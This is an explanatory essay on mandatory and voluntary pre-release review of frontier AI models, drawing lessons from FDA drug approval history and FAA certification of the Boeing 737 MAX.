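# Independent review of AI models before release, and its precedents in medicines, aviation and chemicals

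## What it means to review an AI model before release

Pre-release review means examining an AI model, or its developer's safety measures, before people outside the company can use the model. Governments have long required something like it for medicines, aircraft and many chemicals. Review of AI models is only a few years old, and much of it still depends on developers' consent. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. People who favour review worry that the next such model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into computer networks on its own, and that the company selling it might have missed this or had reasons not to look hard for it.

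### From training to release

A developer first trains the model on vast amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model predicts that data well. The model then learns from chosen examples in fine-tuning, and in reinforcement learning it attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. These later rounds turn a text predictor into an assistant, teach it to refuse some requests and often add considerable skill. Lawmakers tend to identify frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, shows that the later rounds count toward the total.

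Then the company's staff start using the model. This internal use may begin months before release. According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may also read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. By the time that paper appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, says it is unclear whether companies assess systems used internally the way they assess the ones they sell.

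Many developers also let outsiders test a model before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers set up, distinguishes two kinds of outside tester. Some use a different method to see whether a company's safety conclusions hold up, while others add expertise or staff that the company lacks. For example, if a company employs no virologists and brings one in, that person helps with the company's own testing but does not provide a check on it.

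Release means making the model available to people outside the company that built it. Usually the company runs the model on its own computers and sells access as a service. California's Act defines "deploy" as giving a third party the model to use, modify or copy, but excludes doing so mainly for development or evaluation, so sending a model to an outside tester does not count. Release can also be partial. By May 2026 Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected technology companies because it could find and potentially exploit software flaws, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*.

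In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, called weights, and anyone can copy and run them. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it runs as a service can cut off access the same day, but if a reviewer finds one after the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies.

A review could take place at any of these points. Reviewers mostly examine ordinary products just before sale, and Kwon and Casper argue that AI rules have adopted both this timing and the assumption behind it, that risk begins when a product reaches the market. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, enforcement starts only once a model leaves the company. Kwon and Casper object that an internal model changes continually, without the numbered versions customers expect, so an assessment is soon out of date and outsiders can't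 tell. Some developers have moved toward earlier checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, states that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These are a company's own policies, though. An outside reviewer working that early would need to be based more or less permanently at the company, and would be judging an unfinished model.

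### Five arrangements that people call review

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related practices. For someone who wants to know whether a dangerous model will reach the public, it is more useful to distinguish reviews by who makes the final decision and what happens if the reviewer never answers.

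| Arrangement | What the developer does | Who decides on release | If the reviewer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells an authority about itself or its model | The developer | Release goes ahead |
| Published safety report | Publishes its own account of the risks | The developer | There is no reviewer to wait for |
| Audit | Lets an outside party check its conduct against rules | The developer | Release goes ahead, though a missing audit may break the law |
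| Certification | Seeks a statement that it meets a written standard | The developer, if the scheme is voluntary | No certificate, but a voluntary scheme does not stop the release |
| Approval | Submits evidence and waits | A public authority | The model stays unreleased, unless the law treats silence as consent |

One statute can contain several of these. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls it the first US law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the Senate's engrossed version) also contains a notification requirement. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without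 a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's identity, addresses, ownership and contacts, and contains no information about whether the model is safe.

Illinois also copies California's duty to publish a safety report. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which both states define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California lets the company publish the report when it releases the model, so nobody outside the company has to have read it before then. The Act forbids materially false statements and requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. But a company with a lenient framework could truthfully disclose a worrying result and still release the model.

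From 2028, an auditor must check each year whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties under Illinois law. Because the audit is annual, a company can release a model and replace it between audits. The auditor examines the company's conduct and internal controls, so a company that followed its procedures can pass even if its model is dangerous. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, about the smallest the audit duty covers, those penalties equal 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue.

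A certificate states that a product or company meets a written standard, and customers can look for it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treated voluntary certification as useful groundwork that would probably be insufficient without government involvement. The word can be confusing, because in aviation a certificate is compulsory and so works as a form of approval. Certification also depends on a standard worth meeting, and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote in September 2026 that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains "notoriously difficult".

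An overworked or timid authority that fails to act holds up every model if the law requires approval before release, but lets every model through if the law requires only notices, reports or audits. Much of the argument over mandatory review is about which of these failures is worse. A legislature can soften an approval requirement by setting a deadline after which a model counts as approved if the authority hasn't responded, which can make the system much closer to notification. It can also give the authority power to halt releases without requiring it to approve each one, so that a model goes out unless the authority intervenes.

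### Independent of whom

Nearly every proposal calls for an independent reviewer. A reviewer might be independent of the developer's control, the developer's money, or ministers, but few bodies are independent of all three.

Under the Illinois law, a developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, though the payment may not depend on the findings. An auditor with no stake in the developer can therefore still depend on it for future business. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations, which makes them vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they evaluate.

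Reviewers can lose access as well as money. Most outside testers see an unreleased model only because its developer invited them, and the developer can stop inviting them. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from the safety research group Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be a disappointment but "by no means an existential threat" to Redwood. Groups whose main work is testing unreleased models may not be able to say the same. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures, cool-off periods and a way of resolving disputes, which are sensible precautions within a programme that OpenAI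 set up.

Government testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), do not need developers' business to survive. But they answer to politicians, who may want a domestic company to beat its competitors or may hold a grudge against one that has opposed them. A fixed term for the agency's head, or a budget that ministers cannot easily cut, gives some protection from this pressure. CAISI and AISI also test by agreement, so they too need the developer's cooperation to get access to the model.

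### Where the idea came from

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, traces calls for an "FDA for AI" to 2017. The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine may go on sale. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt, an early proponent, compared complex drugs to algorithms whose workings nobody can readily inspect, and thought dangerous algorithms might cause crises like those that had shaped the FDA. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. He also called for independent audits.

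*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July 2023. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily agree with every claim. The paper based its case on three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and capabilities spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments needed safety standards, information about what developers were doing, and a way to enforce compliance. For enforcement, they considered voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that punishes violations after the fact, and a government licence to deploy a model widely. To get the licence, a developer would have to show that it met the safety standards, much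 as a drug company must put a medicine through testing.

They also considered requiring a licence to develop a model, because a model can be stolen before release and because use by a developer's own staff blurs the line between development and deployment. There were precedents: experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone flies them, and US law requires most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens to register and submit to inspection. But they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive. They worried that rules would be fixed too early, that regulators would lack the expertise to stand up to industry, and that established companies would gain power. The paper is better read as an account of when licensing would become warranted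 than as a call for it immediately.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called the idea a recipe for "technological stagnation". The AI Now Institute saw promise in making companies vet their systems before release, but feared "check-box certification" and that the industry would capture the agency.

The idea resurfaced in May 2026 in a White House that had mostly tried to remove barriers to AI. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process that would allow the release of new models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) suggested that CAISI might do the reviewing. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump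 AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, the technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, and the executive order that President Trump signed in June disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

"Proven safe" is a demanding standard for an AI model. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) supports mandatory review but concedes that the drug comparison is imperfect, because a drug is a discrete compound with a known formula, while a model's behaviour shifts with fine-tuning, its users and the systems it connects to. The article describes hacking ability as the most testable danger, since a model either exploits a given vulnerability or does not. That seems right when the model succeeds, but a failure is harder to interpret because the same model may succeed next month with better tools.

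### What any design has to settle

Drafters of a review law must decide which models it covers, who reviews them and what evidence reviewers see. A computing-power threshold is fairly easy to apply but rather blunt, and California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors to be available for Illinois, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Reviewers could be given the developer's summary, the underlying results or the model itself. Illinois auditors may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read the documents on its premises and restrict their notes.

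A reviewer might only publish an opinion, or might also have the power to delay a release, attach conditions to it or refuse it. A review scheme also has to settle who pays and who else may take part. Illinois charges large developers for administering its law, and they also pay their own auditors. To widen participation, Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers and computing resources for academic researchers. Communities that a model might harm, and poorer countries where people will use it, also have a stake in the verdict, but they seldom have the money or access to contest it.

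## Medicines: no sale without approval

The company that wants to sell a new medicine runs and pays for the trials, so it produces nearly all of the evidence for the FDA's decision. FDA staff judge that evidence, and since 1962 they have also had a say in how the company gathers it.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before testing a new drug in people, a company files an investigational new drug application with the FDA, which contains laboratory and animal results and a detailed plan for human trials. The company may start the trials 30 days later unless the FDA objects. Peltzman (1973) writes in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the FDA can order changes to a trial, or end it, at any point if the drug looks unsafe or ineffective.

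Human testing has three phases. In the first, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug to show what dose people tolerate. In the second, perhaps a few hundred patients with the condition it is meant to treat, such as high blood pressure, take it to give an early idea of whether it works. The third can involve thousands of patients, and researchers usually assign them at random to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment. By the 1970s, fewer than one in ten compounds that entered human trials became products, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

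The company and FDA staff agree in advance on an end point, the outcome used to judge whether the drug has worked. This stops the company from searching the results afterwards for whichever measure makes the drug look best. Some end points are surrogates, early signs that stand in for the outcome patients care about. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives the example of a shrinking tumour, which doctors can observe sooner than remission.

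The company then submits its results in a new drug application, which can run to tens of thousands of pages. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and the FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Reviewers have to accept some imperfection in this evidence. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist Seidman reported a remark by one of the FDA's statistical consultants that none of the tests the consultant examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards.

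The FDA aims to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs, but KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires it to meet these targets. If a review runs late, the drug stays off the market. The targets grew out of a 1992 law that had companies start paying fees for review.

For difficult cases the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, though it does not have to follow their advice. Seidman quotes an official who considered the responsibility too heavy for one agency and called outside advice "a means of widening the base of decision-making". The staff then weigh the benefits against the risks, and may approve the drug, turn it down or ask for more work. The label on an approved drug lists the uses the company has proved, the doses and the known dangers. The company may promote the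 drug only for those uses. The FDA has very little control over doctors, who can still prescribe it for other uses.

Rare side effects often appear only once far more people take the drug. Doctors and companies report suspected harm, and the FDA searches electronic health records for patterns. It can require further studies, publish safety warnings, add a boxed warning (the most serious kind) to the label, or seek to take the drug off the market. The AI Now Institute judges these powers much weaker than the power to refuse approval, though a company that expects to bring more drugs to the FDA has reason to cooperate. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a worldwide review, gives a median of ten years from launch to first withdrawal for drugs introduced after 1960.

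### The disasters behind the law

Congress built this system in stages, usually after something had gone badly wrong. A 1906 act dealt mostly with labels. In 1937 an American manufacturer dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture as an elixir without testing it for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, including children. No law required the manufacturer to show that the product was safe, and the FDA seized the bottles on the grounds that "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none.

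The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the agency did not reject the application within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug. The FDA could not demand proof that a drug worked. It also did not supervise trials, so a company could give doctors an unapproved drug as research, and the doctors did not have to tell their patients that it was experimental.

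Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in other countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked its sale in the United States because the company had not tested it adequately. Seidman reports that 1,200 American doctors still received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of whom they reported as pregnant. Women who took these tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities.

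The 1938 law kept thalidomide off the market, though Seidman attributes this to luck and a degree of courage that no system should count on. The law's weak point was experimental use, so in 1962 Congress gave the FDA power over trials. It also abolished automatic approval. The best-known part of the 1962 amendments, and the rule economists later attacked most heavily, was the requirement to prove that a drug works. This would not have prevented the thalidomide disaster, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive drugs of doubtful value, but Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted on them without the thalidomide scandal.

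### How often approval goes wrong

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 and counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% had at least one such event, according to the medical news service Healio (2017). There were 61 boxed warnings, 59 communications and 3 withdrawals, and the median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

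Most of the drugs in that third stayed on sale with better warnings. If only drugs that the FDA should never have approved count as mistakes, the figure is closer to three in 222. The true figure could be higher, since the study could include only harm that somebody had noticed and acted on.

Downing and colleagues also found that drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn had raised this suspicion in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They examined the approval times of new drugs from 1950 to 2004 for changes after Congress introduced deadlines, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter acknowledged them but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised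 Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline later had severe safety problems. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* puts the figure for the other 226 drugs at 5%. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

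Reviewers may be rushing to meet the deadline, or difficult drugs may take until the last moment to review and would have caused safety problems anyway. Downing and colleagues found that drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events. This fits the second explanation better, because the quickest reviews are unlikely to be the most careful. Both explanations could be partly right, and they are hard to separate because nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random.

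The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate end point, but the company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. In Downing and colleagues' sample, safety events were 2.2 times as frequent among these drugs as among the others. A more recent paper, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%).

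This is not comparable with the earlier 32%, because most of the actions were additions to ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Boxed warnings, safety communications and safety withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%. The later status of the drugs' original approvals is probably more informative. By the time of the study, 33 drugs had moved to traditional approval, 8 had not changed status and 11 had left the market. Only two of these 11 left for safety reasons, so the larger risk of approving drugs on early signs of benefit may be that the benefit never appears.

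### What the 1962 law cost

A count of harmful drugs leaves out the useful ones that arrived late or never, and Peltzman tried to measure that loss. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, meaning drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had marketed before, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments, he fitted an equation to data from 1948–62 in which the number of new drugs depended on recent prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already invented. Projected forward, the equation gave about 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

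Peltzman did not think those 25 were the useless drugs that Congress wanted to get rid of. He reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing bad drugs by mistake before 1962, they should have prescribed them less as they learned, but demand for new drugs mostly held up. He also went through the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. On a deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20%) were ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70 (about 10%). The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and Peltzman calculated that wasted spending cancelled out about the same share of new drugs' benefits in both periods. He concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. That figure leaves out drug safety, which he covered in a separate study that Seidman calls highly speculative.

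At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. The earlier decline did not undermine Peltzman's argument, because his equation already accounted for it. Grabowski and colleagues found that the number of important new drugs had fallen according to most academic lists and one of the FDA's own earlier rankings.

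Their own objection to Peltzman was stronger. His equation did not account for research getting harder, or for companies and doctors becoming more cautious after thalidomide, so he blamed regulation for any decline those had caused. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the whole FDA staff had "gone fishing" for a couple of years.

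Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison because its drug companies resembled American ones but worked under a very different regulatory system. They counted the new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this measure fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects everything except the US law, the law roughly doubled the research cost per drug. Their fuller statistical model estimated a 2.3-fold increase. The comparison is limited because the British figures start only in 1960. Britain also tightened its own rules during the decade, and British companies developed drugs for the American market, both of which would make the estimate too low.

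The 1962 law seems to have made new drugs much more expensive to develop, though Peltzman overstated how much of the decline it caused. It may also have favoured big companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinationals. None of these estimates include the injuries the law prevented, so they cannot show whether it did more good than harm. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economics paper, puts a very high value on speed and credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with "unprecedented net benefits". But that was during a pandemic, when a month's delay did far more harm than usual.

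### Two errors, one of them easier to see

A drug regulator can approve a drug that does more harm than good, or it can refuse or delay a drug that would have helped. Demanding more evidence makes a harmful approval less likely. It may also show that a drug works after a small trial left doubt, but patients wait while the company collects the evidence, and some companies give up.

Doctors can often identify the patients harmed by an approved drug and trace their injuries to it, but if a patient dies waiting for a drug to be approved, the family may never learn that it existed. In the 1970s the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held more hearings to criticise approvals than the agency had tried to count, and that he could not find a single one about a failure to approve. Officials who wanted to avoid trouble therefore had a reason to withhold approval.

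Seidman describes someone at the FDA who distrusted the drug companies, thought there were already enough drugs on the market, and was able to block approvals of heart drugs. The FDA approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972. Managers eventually decided there was a problem and began removing bottlenecks. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had criticised the FDA for falling behind Britain, told the Senate in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly.

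One of the critics' examples of a drug available in Britain but not in the United States was practolol, which some heart patients with asthma could take when they could not tolerate the American alternative. Its manufacturer withdrew the tablets from general use in the mid-1970s because they had damaged some patients' eyes.

Regulators can also face pressure to approve drugs. Companies lobby for approval all the time, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told a Senate hearing that their influence was a thousand times that of consumer groups. Patients sometimes organise too. The people who might die because of a delay are rarely visible, but during the AIDS epidemic many people with HIV knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and in 1988 activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters.

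### What AI Now took from this history

In 2023 the AI Now Institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others to discuss whether AI needs an FDA. Many answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." The group did not seek consensus, so its lessons are best read as informed opinion.

AI Now attributes much of the FDA's strength to its control over entry to the market. A drug company has a strong reason to cooperate because it cannot sell its product without approval, whereas a large technology company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. The FDA is also well funded. Its budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the American enforcement on AI, had $430 million in 2023.

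Review also produces knowledge. Drug companies once sold products that nobody understood well, and they began to investigate them properly because the FDA required evidence. FDA staff also analyse the companies' data themselves, sometimes disagree with the companies' conclusions, and since 2007 have had to publish the analysis behind approvals of new drugs. AI Now contrasts this with red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's weaknesses, usually with methods and measures that the developer has chosen. An AI reviewer could borrow the end point from drug trials by agreeing with the developer on a test and a passing result before anyone runs the test.

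AI Now also wants developers to demonstrate benefits, because no one can weigh risks against unmeasured benefits. This would be difficult for developers of general-purpose models, who rarely make claims specific enough to test. It would also copy the most disputed part of drug law, the requirement to prove that drugs work. Peltzman objected to the cost of meeting that requirement.

For similar reasons, AI Now thinks FDA-style approval suits particular applications better than the general models they are built on. For those models, it would at least require clear documentation, including of the training data. It also points out that doctors can decline to prescribe a drug the FDA approved on weak evidence, and insurers can decline to pay for it. Few people can do the same with AI, which an employer or a bank may use on someone who never learns of it.

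## Aviation: certification, and what happened when it was delegated

An aircraft maker needs official approval before an airliner carries passengers, much as a drug company does before it sells a medicine. FDA staff judge the drug company's evidence themselves, whereas in American aviation the manufacturer's employees make many of the official findings on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). US airlines had an excellent safety record under this arrangement, but the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX under it.

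### Three certificates

An airliner needs separate approvals for its design, its factory and each finished aircraft. The type certificate covers the design. A textbook chapter, GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, defines it as the authority's statement that the design meets all applicable requirements, and adds that it does not permit anyone to operate an aircraft. A production certificate allows the maker to build copies of the approved design. The FAA audits the maker's quality system before granting one, according to the agency's *Production Certificates*. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. A maker with a production certificate can obtain that certificate without proving the design again.

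The FAA's *How it Works* describes a seven-phase process that starts with a briefing from the maker. Early on, the two sides agree which rules apply to the design and how the maker will show that it meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test, flight test or inspection. If the design has a feature that the rules did not anticipate, the FAA can write special conditions for it. The maker must then show compliance, and the FAA must find that the maker has done so. Settling the requirements early spares the maker surprises, but it also means the FAA decides where to look hardest partly from the maker's description of the design.

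A new version of an old design can get an amended type certificate. The 737 received its original certificate in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. New versions generally have to meet current rules where the design has changed, with exceptions where this would be impractical. For example, the FAA let Boeing build the MAX without a crew-alerting system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Such systems have been common in new designs since 1982.

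### One failure in a billion hours

Under FAA guidance, each type of failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which means it occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure came from rough arithmetic. Older airliners had a serious accident about once every million hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted faulty systems in new designs to cause no more than one serious accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred potentially catastrophic types of failure, so each could occur no more than once in a billion hours.

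A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours, so nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by test flights. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. If a device fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup is equally reliable, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one fault, such as a software error, can disable both. Partly for this reason, the rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

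Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often, roughly once in ten million flight hours for "hazardous" ones and once in 100,000 for "major" ones. A maker that underestimates a failure's severity therefore sets itself an easier target. Estimates of how often new technology will fail can also be wrong. In 2013 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, noted that Boeing had expected the new lithium batteries on its 787 to emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. By then, two serious battery incidents had occurred in fewer than 100,000 flight hours.

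### Company employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything in an airliner's design, and the people who understand the design best usually work for its maker. The agency has delegated work to them for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. The most detailed account of how delegation worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

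In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which a unit within a company can act for the FAA. Boeing pays the members of its unit, who were called authorised representatives at the time of the MAX, but they have a duty to represent the FAA. The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and keep anything novel or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing (32%). By November 2016, four months before the final certificate, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). These counts don't reflect how important each task was, but several investigations concluded that the FAA had delegated work it should have kept.

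An FAA office inspects the unit's work and is supposed to concentrate on the riskiest parts. The office for Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate way to determine how many staff this supervision required, and that the problems inspectors found were often minor, such as paperwork errors.

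Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of work on the MAX. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A year earlier, Boeing had agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, and the settlement barred the two most senior people in the unit from advocating for the company. Work that stayed with the FAA did not always get an independent decision either. The House committee describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own engineers over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

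### How reviewers missed the flight-control software

To compete with Airbus's new A320neo, Boeing fitted the 737 with larger, more efficient engines. Their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push it down, and could do so again after the pilots raised it.

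Boeing also wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, the company might face more demanding certification and training "if we emphasize MCAS is a new function". The employees planned to keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

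Boeing told the committee that it never hid MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly named it to regulators and customers and called it new. This may well be true. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification found that the FAA did know something about MCAS, but that the information was fragmented and went to groups that did not talk to each other. The panel believed that if the FAA's engineers had understood the system fully, they would have opened a formal inquiry into it. The most important gaps that the House committee found concerned how MCAS behaved:

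| What people at Boeing knew | When | What the FAA heard |
|---|---|---|
| A company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | 2012 | The committee found no sign that Boeing passed this on, though at least four authorised representatives knew |
| A representative was worried about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation | 2016 | The representative raised it with colleagues, who discounted it, and did not tell the FAA |
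| A redesign let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed | March 2016 | The officials who agreed to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on over 80% of the fleet | August 2017 | Boeing disclosed this after the first crash |

The simulator result mattered because federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. According to the NTSB, Boeing had classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which presumed that the crew would deal with it promptly. Boeing's own analysis indicated that a crew that took ten seconds might lose the aircraft. The assumption about pilots' reaction time therefore determined whether the permitted failure rate was one in 100,000 hours or one in a billion. Boeing also did not analyse the loss of one sensor followed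 by false readings from the other, because it considered that combination extremely improbable, but a single faulty sensor turned out to be enough to activate MCAS.

Boeing said it had no obligation to share the simulator result with the FAA. Its own management had not connected the facts about MCAS either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign, told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. Even a reviewer who asked Boeing's leadership about these points might have been given wrong answers.

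### Two crashes and a grounding

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia gave false readings and triggered MCAS. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew cut power to the part of the controls that MCAS was moving. The captain later reported some of the warnings, but not that the crew had cut the power. The next day, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

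Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advice within days, but neither document named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. In December an FAA risk assessment estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

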